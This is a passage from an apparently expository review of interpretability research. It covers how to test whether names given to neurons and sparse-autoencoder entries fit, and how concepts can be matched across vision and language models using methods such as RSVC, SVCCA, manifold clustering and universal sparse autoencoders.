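Many scoring methods don't penalize a name for being too narrow, or don't penalize it for being too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) proposes two checks that start from a correct name. The first makes the name too narrow by removing the label from some inputs that should have it. The second makes it too broad by adding the label to random inputs. A good score should drop in both checks, but most of the scores examined failed at least one. For instance, the share of top examples that fit the name can't fall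 when extra inputs get the label. F1 would drop to 0.67 if half of the correct labels were removed, and also if the number of labelled inputs doubled.

### Detecting, separating and approximating

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, give a stricter account of what a name means. They treat a human concept and a dictionary entry as sets of inputs and define three degrees of agreement between them. An entry detects a concept if every example of the concept activates the entry. It separates the concept if, in addition, no other input in the data activates the entry. It approximates the concept if the two sets also agree, up to a small error, on possible activations outside the data.

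The entry in the example detects both "tennis" and "ball", but it separates only "ball". An entry that was always active would detect every concept. If the entry would also respond to the full moon, and the collection has no pictures of the moon, then "ball" is a correct name for this collection but not a good approximation, and "round object" might be better. So a name that only summarises the data requires separation, while a name meant to hold for new kinds of input requires approximation. The strongest examples don't even establish detection, because they show that some of the inputs that activate the entry belong to the concept, not that all of the concept's examples activate the entry.

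Zhang and colleagues applied these ideas to 36 SAEs trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B. For each letter of the alphabet, they took the most selective entry among those that were active on at least 70% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) beginning with that letter. Only 5% of these entries closely matched the letter, and most were broader. The entry for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", and in general the entries were disproportionately active on tokens with the letter in second place. A better name would be roughly "the letter near the start". A rule for "b" scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary, so a test on a narrow sample can make a nearly right name look correct.

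The entry found for a concept may be better described by a different concept. Zhang and colleagues looked up the entry for each concept, then looked up the concept that best described that entry. This returned the original concept for only 0.3% of the concepts.

Sometimes a name fits a group of entries better than a single entry. In an SAE without the TopK step, each entry is active on one side of a flat boundary, so one entry can't separate a concept from others that surround it. A group of entries can, if it counts as active only when all its members are. On photographs of ten classes, requiring five entries to be active together raised the F1 for "tench", a fish, from 0.45 to 0.77. With TopK, where whether an entry is active also depends on the values of the others, a single entry was more often enough.

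### Changing one attribute at a time

A name can fit every image in a collection and still be wrong if two attributes always occur together. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested for this by editing images in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 entries on CLIP's and DINOv2's embeddings of two image collections. CUB contains birds with annotations for 312 attributes, such as "striped breast", and COCO contains everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object.

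For each attribute, they first looked for up to three entries that together matched the annotations. Their procedure picks the entry that fits best, sets aside the images it covers, and picks the next entry to fit the remaining images. The group counts as active when any member is active, which suits concepts that an SAE has split into several specialised entries. Zhang and colleagues instead require all members to be active, which suits entries that are individually too broad.

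Klotz and colleagues then used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that were meant to differ in one attribute. After filtering, they had 2,933 pairs of birds, in which one attribute replaced another, and 2,534 pairs of scenes, in which one kind of object disappeared. Their score is

TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

Δ_add is the fraction of pairs in which the entries for the added attribute switched on, minus the fraction in which they switched off. Δ_rem is the same difference for the removed attribute, and the score is Δ_add − Δ_rem. For example, if the added attribute's entries switched on in 40% of the pairs and never switched off, and the removed attribute's entries switched off in 30% and never switched on, the score would be 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7. Untrained SAEs scored close to zero.

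Larger dictionaries often matched the annotations better but responded less reliably to the edits. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's embeddings of the birds, the match with the annotations improved up to 2,048 entries, whereas the TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On the scenes, three of the four types of SAE did worse at the larger sizes, one of them only at 4,096 entries. The fourth, the Matryoshka SAE, learns nested dictionaries of increasing size and improved up to 2,048 entries. With DINOv2, the declines were smaller, and the Matryoshka SAE did best on the birds at the largest sizes. On the scenes, entries that matched the annotations well also did not reliably respond well to edits, as the correlation between the two scores was near zero for groups of entries and negative for single entries.

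One likely reason is that a larger dictionary has more entries that fit the annotations by coincidence. Even an untrained SAE matched the annotations better as its size grew, which is why Klotz and colleagues subtracted its score from the others. Overfitting may have contributed on the small bird collection, where two types of SAE reconstructed new images less well as they grew. It doesn't explain the decline on the scenes, because reconstruction kept improving there. All these dictionaries are far smaller than the one Gao and colleagues used for GPT-4, which had 16 million entries, so the best size found here may not hold at that scale.

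The edits were also imperfect. When the researchers rechecked 150 bird pairs that had passed the automatic filter, they rejected about 11%. Entries for attributes that an edit should not have affected switched on or off in 21% of cases for the birds and 12% for the scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, but 21% is considerable for a test meant to isolate one change.

Their examples include names that are too broad and too narrow. The entry that best matched "sports ball" had four tennis pictures as its strongest examples, one of them without a visible ball, so it probably responds to tennis scenes. The entries for "orange upperparts" also responded strongly to birds with orange underparts, so "orange plumage" would be more accurate.

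### Can people predict where a concept will appear?

Annotations cover only the concepts that someone thought to list. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether people could understand a dictionary entry from examples. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants. The SAE entries came from six vision models. Two were supervised models, trained on labelled images, and four were foundation models, which serve as a basis for many tasks. Of these four, DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from unlabelled images, while CLIP and SigLIP learn from images with text.

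Participants saw nine images that strongly activated an entry, heatmaps of where it was active, and a synthetic image made to activate it. Some then clicked where they expected the entry to be active in a new image. A click scored 50 if the activation there equaled the image's average and 100 if it was the highest in the image. Others described the entry in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues measured how similar people's descriptions of the same entry were.

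| Model | Location score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.52 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (supervised, smaller) | 80.3 | 0.49 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.44 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.46 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.44 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.43 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size. DINOv2 had the lowest location score and the lowest agreement, yet people were most confident about its entries, so confidence in a name appears to be a poor sign that the name is right.

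CLIP and DINOv3 score only slightly below the smaller supervised model, at least on location. The choice of entries may also have favoured the supervised models, because Colin and colleagues selected the entries that mattered most for classifying ImageNet photographs, and models trained on labelled objects are likely to have entries that correspond to such objects. Across the six models, the location score was higher when the entries' activations were more concentrated (a rank correlation of 0.91). It was not significantly related to accuracy, though six models are too few to rule out a moderate relation.

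The study also exposed a flaw in an older test, in which people use example images to choose which of two new images activates a unit. When Colin and colleagues replaced the helpful examples with nearly uninformative ones, people should have been right 50% of the time, but they were right 60% of the time for the network ResNet-50 and 54% for ViT-B/32, presumably by ruling out the wrong image. ResNet-50 had scored higher in the original test, 83% against 80%, but ViT-B/32 scored further above its baseline, by 26 percentage points against 23.

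### Names in comparisons between models

A slightly wrong name misdescribes one concept in a single model, but in a comparison it can create a similarity or a difference that doesn't exist. Suppose one network has a unit for white dogs and another has a unit for brown dogs. If each unit's mask covers 100 of the collection's 1,000 dog pixels and nothing else, both units have an IoU of 0.1 with "dog", above the threshold of 0.04. Network Dissection could then name both units "dog", although their masks share no pixels.

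It is just as easy to mistake one shared concept for two different ones. People described one of AlexNet's units as detecting windows, while Network Dissection named it "chequered". If two networks contained the same unit and a different method named it in each, comparing the names would suggest that each network has a concept the other lacks.

Using one naming method for both networks reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the activations of one AlexNet layer, which leaves the network's output unchanged if the next layer undoes the rotation. After the rotation, 80% fewer distinct concepts matched a unit. Counting names would therefore make the original and rotated networks look very different, although they carry the same information. Colin and colleagues' results suggest a similar risk for SAE entries. People agree less about the entries of DINOv2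 than about those of ViT-B, so some differences between the two models' lists of names would come from the naming. Comparing the inputs that activate two entries avoids both errors. The overlap between these inputs is zero for the white and brown dogs and complete for the unit with two names.

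## How can concepts found separately in two networks be matched?

Researchers usually match concepts by running the same inputs through both networks and comparing how the concepts respond. They can't match them by number, because the numbering in each dictionary is arbitrary: entry 1,207 of one network's dictionary and entry 88 of another's may both respond to stripes. They also can't compare the concept vectors directly, because the vectors belong to different activation spaces, which may not even have the same number of dimensions.

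An early method, *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018), avoided part of the problem by starting from labelled concepts, so it was clear in advance which concepts corresponded. For each concept, it learned a vector of weights for the network's units. Fong and Vedaldi could then compare networks by the distances between each network's vectors, for example by checking whether "dog" lies closer to "cat" than to "car" in both. Another early method, *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023), used correlated activations instead of labels to find units that recur across many networks. Kondapaneni and colleagues point out that this doesn't measure how similar two networks are overall or find the units that explain their differences.

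### Pairing concepts by correlation

The simplest way to match two dictionaries is to correlate the coefficients of every concept in one with those of every concept in the other. The result might look like this, with invented values:

| | Striped animal (network 2) | Striped fabric (network 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes (network 1) | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Zebra (network 1) | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Matching each concept in network 1 to its most correlated concept in network 2 pairs both with "striped animal" and leaves "striped fabric" unmatched. A one-to-one matching instead maximises the total correlation. It pairs "stripes" with "striped fabric" and "zebra" with "striped animal", for a total of 1.5, compared with 1.0 for the other possible pairing. This excludes the highest correlation in the table, between "stripes" and "striped animal". One-to-one matching also pairs every concept, even one that has no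 real counterpart, so a match means little without its score.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied best-partner matching to SAEs trained on language models from the Pythia, Gemma and Llama families. They ran the same text through both models and correlated the SAE entries token by token, which requires both models to split text into the same tokens. They then removed pairs of entries whose strongest tokens were only punctuation, spaces or markers, pairs with no keyword in common among their five strongest tokens, and pairs that shared a partner. About 20% of the pairs typically remained.

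Lan and colleagues used two scores to test whether the remaining concepts are also arranged alike, so that two concepts whose vectors lie close together in one model have partners that lie close together in the other. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) drops the directions with little variance, then finds the linear combinations that correlate best between the two spaces. RSA compares the distances between concept vectors directly. For a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, against 0.009 when they paired the same concepts at random. RSA was 0.195, against 0.0004. The arrangements are therefore related, but they match much less closely in their actual distances than when each space can be stretched to fit the other.

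Some groups of concepts matched especially well. In one pair of layers from two Pythia models, 24 concepts for emotions had an SVCCA score of 0.83, compared with 0.15 for random pairings within the group. Concepts for countries also matched significantly better than random pairings in Pythia, but not in the pair of Gemma layers that Lan and colleagues report in detail (0.39 compared with 0.17, p = 0.07).

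The test isn't circular, because the pairs are chosen by their activations but scored on their concept vectors. However, random pairing is an easy baseline to beat, and the scores cover only the fifth of the pairs that passed the filters. The Gemma comparisons also used only 22,500 tokens for dictionaries of 16,384 entries. An entry active once in 10,000 tokens would be active about twice in that text, far too rarely for a reliable correlation. Lan and colleagues conclude that the models share subspaces of similar concepts, while a notable fraction of the concepts is specific to each SAE.

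Newer work suggests that much of this mismatch comes from the SAEs. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) compared four language models of about a billion parameters each, from four families with different tokenizers, so they cut the text only where a token ends in every model. They trained a separate SAE for each model and paired every concept with its best-correlated partner, which yields correlations at least as high as any one-to-one matching could. A single dictionary trained on all four models still had correlations between models 1.8 times as high as the separate SAEs did. Training had encouraged this agreement, so the figure alone doesn't prove that the models share so many concepts. But the single dictionary also kept 96.6% of the variance that the separate SAEs explained, so concepts common to all four models can describe each model almost as well as its own SAE does.

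Separate SAEs can also reveal agreement between two models without anyone pairing the SAEs' entries. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) took random samples of 1,000 inputs and measured the overlap between each input's ten nearest neighbours in two models. The overlap was typically higher when neighbours were computed from SAE coefficients rather than the original activations, especially for models of different kinds of data. This measure depends only on which inputs have similar coefficients, so the numbering of the entries doesn't matter, but it doesn't identify which concepts the models share.

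### Predicting a concept instead of finding its partner

Two extracted concepts can correlate weakly because of how they were extracted, even if both networks contain the same information. Kondapaneni and colleagues give the example of one extraction that merges a dog's ears and snout into a single concept, while the other keeps them separate. If ears and snout vary independently and equally strongly, the merged concept correlates with the separate "ears" concept at only 1/√2 ≈ 0.71.

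Their method, Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts (RSVC), therefore extracts a concept from one network and tries to predict it from the other network's activations. For a given class, such as "barbell", it collects the images that either network assigns to the class and cuts them into patches. It factorises each network's activations into ten concepts, as CRAFT does, and computes the coefficients of every concept on the common set of patches. Let u be the list of coefficients of one concept in network 1, and A₂ the activation matrix of network 2 for the same n patches. The method looks for a list w, with one weight for each neuron of network 2, that minimises

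(1/n) ‖A₂w − u‖² + λ‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. This penalty sets many weights to zero, so the prediction uses few neurons and is less likely to fit accidents of the data. The similarity score is the correlation between the predicted coefficients A₂w and the true ones, u, on patches that played no part in fitting w. The researchers then repeat the procedure in the other direction, because network 2 may be able to predict a concept of network 1 that has no equal in the reverse comparison.

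If network 2 in the example has separate neurons for ears and snouts, the regression can add them up and predict the merged concept perfectly, with a score of 1 instead of the 0.71 from direct correlation. In the experiments, regression also usually gave higher scores than the best direct correlation. Kondapaneni and colleagues therefore treat direct correlation as a noisy lower bound, useful mainly for quick comparisons of many layers.

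A high score means that some weighted sum of network 2's neurons follows the concept. The network may still not represent the concept as a unit, since the regression can combine parts that the network uses separately. A low score doesn't rule out that network 2 encodes the concept, because a linear regression can miss nonlinear relationships. In the four-image example, the regression couldn't predict stripes from model A's colour and shape numbers, even though their product gives the answer exactly.

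To explain a low score, Kondapaneni and colleagues display the patches where the prediction is much too low and those where it is much too high. The strongest examples don't explain it, because the squared error penalises mistakes on the largest coefficients most, so the true and the predicted concept often have the same top images and disagree only on the rest. In the pink-square experiment, the patches where the prediction was too low showed the square, while many where it was too high showed ordinary background. This suggests that the second network, which had learned to ignore the square, couldn't distinguish it from background. The two concepts it predicted well responded to the eider's black and white pattern and to water.

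A more natural case involves two networks trained on ImageNet, the image network ResNet-50 and the small vision transformer ViT-S. One of ResNet-50's concepts for the class "barbell" responds mostly to hands and arms lifting a barbell. When this response was predicted from ViT-S, the prediction was too high for weight plates and gym equipment, and too low for people, hands and squat racks. Kondapaneni and colleagues conclude that ViT-S has no feature for hands lifting weights. When they gave two sets of these images to ChatGPT-4o, it described a similar difference, between people exercising and the equipment. But many of the top images for ResNet-50's concept also show the uprights of a squat rack. The images establish that ViT-S lacks something in these scenes. Determining whether that is the hands, the rack or the combination would require a further test, such as editing the hands or the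 rack out of the images.

Changing a network's training gives a better check on such interpretations. Two copies of ResNet-18 trained on the same bird data from different random starting points had highly similar concepts. A third copy, trained on cars as well as birds, developed a concept for the racing stripe on a Shelby Mustang. A copy trained only on birds couldn't reproduce this concept and sometimes confused it with the colour blue. One would hope to find this difference, but the researchers also found others with no clear meaning, including a poorly predicted concept related to sandy textures.

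### Does a poorly predicted concept affect decisions?

A concept may be hard to predict only on images where it doesn't affect the output. The replacement test checks for this by replacing one concept's coefficients in network 1 with values predicted from network 2, rebuilding the activations and passing them to network 1's head. It then repeats the process with values predicted from network 1's own activations, so that the regression's own errors don't count as a difference between the networks.

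Suppose an image has a coefficient of 4 for "hands" and 1 for "plates". If the concept vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the rebuilt activation is (4, 1). If the head computes a₁ + a₂ for "barbell" and 4a₂ for "dumbbell", "barbell" scores 5 and "dumbbell" scores 4, so the head chooses "barbell". Now suppose the "hands" coefficient is replaced with a predicted value. If the prediction from network 1's own activations is 3.8, the scores become 4.8 and 4, and the head still chooses "barbell". If the prediction from network 2's activations is only 1.5, the scores become 2.5 and 4, and the head switches to "dumbbell".

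Kondapaneni and colleagues measured how far each replacement moved the activations, how much it changed the output scores and how often it left the predicted class unchanged. They compared four pairs of networks.

| Pair | Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Clearly different |
| ViT-S and ViT-L, a larger version | ImageNet | Clearly different |
| ResNet-50 and ViT-S | ImageNet | Roughly equal |
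| DINO and MAE, two vision transformers that first learned without labels | ImageNet, then birds | Roughly equal |

Across the pairs, activations moved further as the predictions got worse. The outputs changed only if the concept was also important to network 1's decision, as measured by concept integrated gradients, which estimates how much each concept contributes to an output. Most concepts had a similarity above about 0.6, but in every pair except DINO and MAE, the other network predicted some important concepts badly. For instance, one ViT-S concept responded to mixed fruit that includes strawberries. ResNet-50 could barely predict it, and replacing the concept's coefficients noticeably changed ViT-S's outputs.

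However, such concepts were rare. Kondapaneni and colleagues attribute most of the difference between networks to concepts of medium similarity and medium importance, which together change the outputs considerably. If they are right, a list of the most distinctive concepts misrepresents how two networks differ, because it omits many small differences in concepts that both networks have in some form.

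The replacement test supports only part of this claim. It shows what happens in network 1 when one of its concepts takes network 2's values, but it doesn't use network 2's head. ViT-S may recognise a barbell by the plates and give the same answer as ResNet-50. Explaining why two networks disagree about a particular image would also require examining how network 2 reached its decision.

### Comparing how concepts group the inputs

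So far, a concept has been a list of coefficients. If concepts are regions with no fixed shape, the coefficients of a linear factorisation may describe them badly. In *Beyond Scalars*, Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2025) define a concept as a manifold and find it by clustering activations. They first compress the activations to 50 dimensions with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together. They then apply HDBSCAN, which finds dense groups of points without needing their number or shape specified.

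Each input gets a membership value between 0 and 1 for every cluster. The value depends on how far the input is from the cluster's densest points and how much of an outlier it is. An input between two clusters can belong partly to both, and an isolated input may belong to none.

The method compares two networks by measuring how similarly they separate each pair of inputs. It generalises the Rand index, which applies to clusters with sharp boundaries and gives the fraction of pairs that are together in both clusterings or apart in both. Suppose one network groups the four example images by colour and the other by stripes. Of the six pairs, two are together only in the first clustering, two only in the second, and two are apart in both, so the index is 2/6 ≈ 0.33. When inputs can belong partially to a cluster, the method computes the distance between the membership values of two inputs in each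 network. It then takes the absolute difference between these two distances, averages it over all pairs and subtracts the result from 1.

The same idea gives a distance between a single concept α in one network and a concept β in the other. With P(i) as the membership of input i in α and Q(i) as its membership in β, it is

d(α, β) = average over pairs (i, j) of | |P(i) − P(j)| − |Q(i) − Q(j)| |

The distance between two concepts is 0 if they separate exactly the same pairs. The sum of these concept distances is at least as large as the overall distance between the networks. Vielhaben and colleagues match the concepts one-to-one so that their total distance is as small as possible.

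Both measures can be misleading when clusters contain few inputs. Two unrelated clusterings into 100 equal groups would have a Rand index of about 0.98, because almost all pairs are apart in both. Two rare concepts that each cover 1% of the inputs and never occur together have a distance of only about 0.04, while two concepts that each cover half of the inputs and disagree on 4% of them have a distance of about 0.08. The unrelated rare concepts thus appear closer than the nearly identical common ones, so rankings by this distance are most meaningful among concepts of similar frequency. The distance also can't distinguish a concept from its absence, since "striped" and "not striped" separate the same pairs.

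In the 2024 preprint, Vielhaben and colleagues tested the manifold definition by comparing layers within the same model. The representation changes gradually from layer to layer, so under a good similarity measure, a layer should usually be most similar to one of its neighbours. For the class token, a vector that summarises the whole image, this was true of 75–100% of layers with manifolds, depending on the model, and 50–91% with spherical clusters. Linear directions and subspaces did worse still. For image patches, manifolds beat spherical clusters by only one layer in each of two models, and single directions did best for one model, DINO. The test also shows only whether the measure follows gradual change within a model, not whether it finds the right matches in a different model.

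The preprint's main comparison covers four vision transformers with the same architecture. One learned from ImageNet labels, CLIP from captioned pictures, DINO from different views of the same image, and MAE by filling in missing parts of images. DINO and MAE were the most similar pair, and all pairs agreed more in the first half of their layers than in the second. Kondapaneni and colleagues also found that concept similarity was highest in early layers and declined with depth, apart from a slight rise near the end. In the sixth layer, the close matches between DINO and MAE included concepts for zebra stripes and blurriness, while the poor matches included complex fine-grained patterns and textures resembling fountains or fog.

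Vielhaben and colleagues also report that stronger supervision goes with less semantic organisation. In layer 11 of CLIP, DINO and MAE, concepts for dogs lay close together, while related concepts were more scattered in the model trained on labels. They suggest that pushing similar classes apart helps such a model avoid confusing them. But they judged the organisation by inspecting maps of the concepts for only four models, and CLIP also differs from the others in its training data. In addition, UMAP preserved distances much less well from the eighth layer of the label-trained model onward, and they warn in the preprint that its clusters there are less trustworthy. Some of the scatter in layer 11 may therefore come from UMAP.

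### Which concepts recur across many models?

Comparisons of two or four models can't show whether a shared concept is common to vision models in general. In the largest study of this kind, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, analysed 162 models, using 22,248 photographs of objects from 1,854 categories. For each model, they computed the similarity of every pair of images in the layer before the output, which gives a table S of the same size for all models. They then approximated it as

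S ≈ WWᵀ

where W has no negative entries, one row for each image and 50 columns. Each column is a concept, which they call a dimension, and its entries say how strongly each image shows it. Two images are similar, on this account, to the extent that they score highly on the same dimensions.

Mahner and colleagues matched the dimensions of each pair of models one to one and computed the squared cosine between partners. A dimension's universality is its average score over the other 161 models. Because the dimensions have no negative values, even unrelated ones overlap somewhat. For example, two dimensions with the values (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0) on four images have a squared cosine of 0.25, while shuffling the images of one of them gives an average of 0.33. Mahner and colleagues corrected for this overlap by shuffling the images, so that a score of 0 means chance and 1 means a perfect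 match with every model.

Universality is a matter of degree, as the scores of the 8,100 dimensions ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Most models had some dimensions near the top of this range and some near the bottom. The ranking changed little when the researchers left out whole families of models or used photographs of cluttered scenes.

People then judged what the 64 strongest images for each of 1,059 dimensions had in common. They found no recognisable theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% showed a common object or meaning, with or without a common appearance. Dimensions based only on appearance, such as colour or texture, were about equally common at every level of universality. The choice of images probably favoured this result, since the collection had twelve pictures from each of 1,854 categories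 and so offered many object categories that networks could represent in common. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that complex scenes, and images that matter little to people, still need to be tested.

However, dimensions that few models share also matter, since removing one from a model's table of similarities typically did as much damage as removing a universal one. A comparison limited to shared, easily named concepts would therefore omit much of what determines which images a model treats as alike.

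It is less clear what makes a model's dimensions universal. Average universality was unrelated to accuracy on ImageNet or to the number of parameters, and it did not differ significantly between architectures or between two sizes of training set. Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality, but some of their comparisons were small. The comparison of three training objectives had nine models, too few for a sizeable estimated effect to reach significance. Among networks with the same architecture and data, the training task mattered a great deal. Networks trained to recognise objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and those trained on tasks such as removing noise had the least universal. All task groups averaged between 0.05 and 0.12, well below the median of 0.22 for the full set. A separate model trained only on faces scored 0.056, about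 half as much as otherwise identical models trained on varied objects. A narrow task or narrow data therefore seems to produce less universal concepts, while the differences between ordinary large vision models may matter little.

Models with more universal dimensions were also better at predicting the activity of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a brain area involved in recognising objects (correlation 0.74), and people's choices of the odd one out among three images (correlation 0.76). Within each model, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted people's choices correctly 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. Further training on human judgements of similarity raised universality in eight of nine models. Mahner and colleagues take these results as a sign that models and brains respond to the same structure in the visual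 world. The difference of five percentage points between the two halves suggests that universality captures only a modest part of what guides people's choices.

### Comparing two imperfect extractions

Suppose two networks encode a concept identically, and each extraction produces coefficients that correlate at 0.8 with the true ones. If the errors of the two extractions are unrelated, the two sets of coefficients correlate at only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Someone who saw just this number might conclude that the networks encode the concept differently.

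One way to get a baseline is to run the extraction twice on the same network and measure how well the results match. Mahner and colleagues found a median agreement of 0.84 between runs, so their highest universality score, 0.54, is 64% of what was attainable. In Vielhaben and colleagues' study, two runs on the same late layer also had an alignment of about 0.84 for most models. SAEs are much less stable, and Ognev and colleagues cite earlier findings that SAEs trained on the same model with different random seeds differ in most of their entries. A poor match between two language models' SAEs may therefore be no worse than the match between two SAEs of a single model.

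RSVC reduces the problem because it extracts the concept from only one network and predicts it from the raw activations of the other. Kondapaneni and colleagues also predict each concept from the activations of the network it came from, as their version of the repeated run. These scores are clearly higher than the scores between networks. But the concept may still be an artefact of the factorisation. If it is, failing to predict it from the second network's activations is weak evidence about what that network lacks.

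Repeated runs reveal only errors that vary between runs. If an algorithm always merges ears and snout in one network and always separates them in the other, both extractions are stable but don't match. A consistent bias can also make networks look more alike than they are, for example if the algorithm imposes the same kind of concept on any data. Mahner and colleagues tested for this by applying their method to untrained networks, image pixels and random noise. All scored close to zero, so the factorisation alone doesn't produce the universal dimensions.

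## How can several networks be described with one set of concepts?

Pairwise matching inherits the errors of each separate extraction and takes more work with every network added. Ten dictionaries form 45 pairs, and the matches may contradict one another. For example, "stripes" in network 1 may match one entry in network 3 directly but a different one when matched through network 2. Alternatively, one dictionary can be trained on all the networks at once. Each entry then applies to every network, so people have to name it only once, and the code computed from one network's activation can be translated into another's activation. Ognev and colleagues' single dictionary for four language models showed that this need not reduce accuracy much. However, the joint training influences which concepts the networks appear to share.

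### The universal sparse autoencoder

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a common dictionary on the last layers of three vision models: DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT trained on ImageNet labels. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three share the same 6,144 code entries. Each entry is therefore a single number in the code and has three concept vectors, one in each model's activation space.

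At each training step, the algorithm picks one model i at random and encodes a batch of its activations,

Z = TopK(W_enc⁽ⁱ⁾(A⁽ⁱ⁾ − b⁽ⁱ⁾))

All three decoders then try to rebuild their own model's activations for the same image patches from this one code. The loss adds up their errors:

L = Σⱼ ‖A⁽ʲ⁾ − Z D⁽ʲ⁾‖

Suppose the encoder of model 1 gives a patch the coefficient 3 for "stripes" and 0 for everything else. If the vector for "stripes" is (0.6, 0.8) in model 1 and (0, 2, 0) in model 2, the decoders produce (1.8, 2.4) and (0, 6, 0). If the true activations are (2, 2.4) and (0, 5, 1), the errors have lengths 0.2 and 1.41, so these two models contribute 1.61 to the loss. Most of that comes from model 2, although the code came from model 1. (In their experiments, Thasarathan and colleagues used absolute errors instead, which they found made training work better and the concepts easier to interpret.)

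The optimiser then adjusts only the encoder and decoder of model i, but the other decoders' errors also determine how the encoder changes. If the encoder put stripes in entry 5 while the other models' decoders read them from entry 1,207, the loss would be large. This scheme is a compromise between encoding with every model at every step, which would take much more memory, and training on random pairs of models, which converged slowly. The crosscoder, a related design, computes one code from all the models' activations together.

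The method requires the models' activations to correspond to the same parts of the same images. DINOv2 divides images into patches of a different size from the other two models, so the researchers interpolated its activations to their grid. They also standardised each model's activations so that no model would dominate the loss because of its scale.

### Measuring how widely a concept is shared

After training, each encoder can run on its own, and a concept may turn out to be active in all three models or in only one. Thasarathan and colleagues say that a concept fires in a model when its coefficient for a patch exceeds a threshold. If pᵢ is the share of all the concept's firings that occur in model i, and M is the number of models, the firing entropy is

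FE = −(1/log M) Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

The normalized entropy is 1 when the concept fires equally often in every model and 0 when it fires in only one. For a concept that fires 900, 900 and 0 times in three models, the shares are ½, ½ and 0, so the normalized entropy is log 2 / log 3 ≈ 0.63.

Equal counts don't imply that the models respond to the same patches. A second measure therefore counts co-fires, the patches on which the concept fires in all the models. The co-firing proportion for a model is the number of co-fires divided by the number of times the concept fires in that model. The following invented cases show how the two measures differ.

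| Firings in models 1, 2 and 3 | Patches in common | Firing entropy | Co-firing proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900, 900, 900 | All 900 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 900, 900, 900 | None | 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 900, 900, 0 | All 900, in models 1 and 2 | 0.63 | 0, 0, undefined |
| 1,400, 200, 200 | 200, in all three | 0.62 | 0.14, 1, 1 |

When three models are compared, a concept that two of them share perfectly can still have a co-firing proportion of 0 because the third model lacks it. An entropy near 0.6 can mean either that two models share the concept or that one model uses it far more than the others.

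### What DINOv2, SigLIP and the ViT have in common

On new ImageNet images, the common dictionary explained 77% of the variance of DINOv2's activations, 61% of SigLIP's and 59% of the ViT's. Separate SAEs explained about 80%, 70% and 70%, so sharing a dictionary reduced the variance explained only slightly for DINOv2 and by around ten percentage points for the other two. Reconstructing a model's activations from another model's code explained less variance than using its own code, but R² was positive for every pair, meaning that the reconstructions were better than predicting the average activation. Without further training, the dictionary also explained 45–75% of the variance on photographs of celebrities and 46–69% on pictures of textures.

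The firing entropies peaked at the maximum of 1, where more than 1,000 of the 6,144 concepts lay, and again around 0.6. Thasarathan and colleagues take the group around 0.6 to be concepts that favour two of the models, though the last row of the table shows that this is not necessarily true. Few concepts had an entropy below 0.2. Those that fired only in DINOv2 included converging lines of perspective, tilted scenes and the top faces of boxes. Those specific to SigLIP, which learned from images with text, often fired for both a thing and its written form, such as star shapes and the word "star", or musical instruments and printed notes.

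To relate universality to importance, Thasarathan and colleagues defined a concept's energy in a model as the squared length of its average contribution to the reconstruction (its average coefficient times its vector). Among the 1,000 concepts with the most energy, a core group co-fired often. Co-fires made up 50–80% of firings for about the first 100 concepts according to the paper's text, and 60–80% for the first 200 according to a caption. The number of co-fires correlated with energy at 0.63 across all concepts and at 0.89 across those with more than 1,000 co-fires. The researchers conclude that the most important concepts are also highly universal.

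Some of this correlation follows from the definitions. If a concept with a vector of length 1 has a coefficient of 1 on 10% of patches, its energy is 0.1² = 0.01. If it is active on 20% of patches, its energy is 0.04, and its co-fires double if the co-firing proportion stays the same. So frequent concepts score high on both measures even if the models don't agree about them especially well. Energy also measures how much a concept contributes to reconstructing activations, not how much it contributes to any decision. When Mahner and colleagues removed single dimensions, they found little evidence that universal ones mattered more.

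The overall co-firing proportion was lower for DINOv2 (0.27) than for SigLIP (0.34) and the ViT (0.33), which led Thasarathan and colleagues to suggest that SigLIP and the ViT share more concepts with each other. The measure is a poor guide to this because a patch where a concept fires only in SigLIP and the ViT doesn't count as a co-fire. Such a patch lowers the proportions of those two models and leaves DINOv2's unchanged. The figures do fit the simpler claim that concepts more often fire in DINOv2 where they don't in the other two.

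### One concept seen through three models

A common code also makes it possible to ask each model for its own picture of a concept. In coordinated activation maximisation, Thasarathan and colleagues pick an entry k and search, separately for each model i, for the image x that maximises

Zₖ⁽ⁱ⁾(x) − λR(x)

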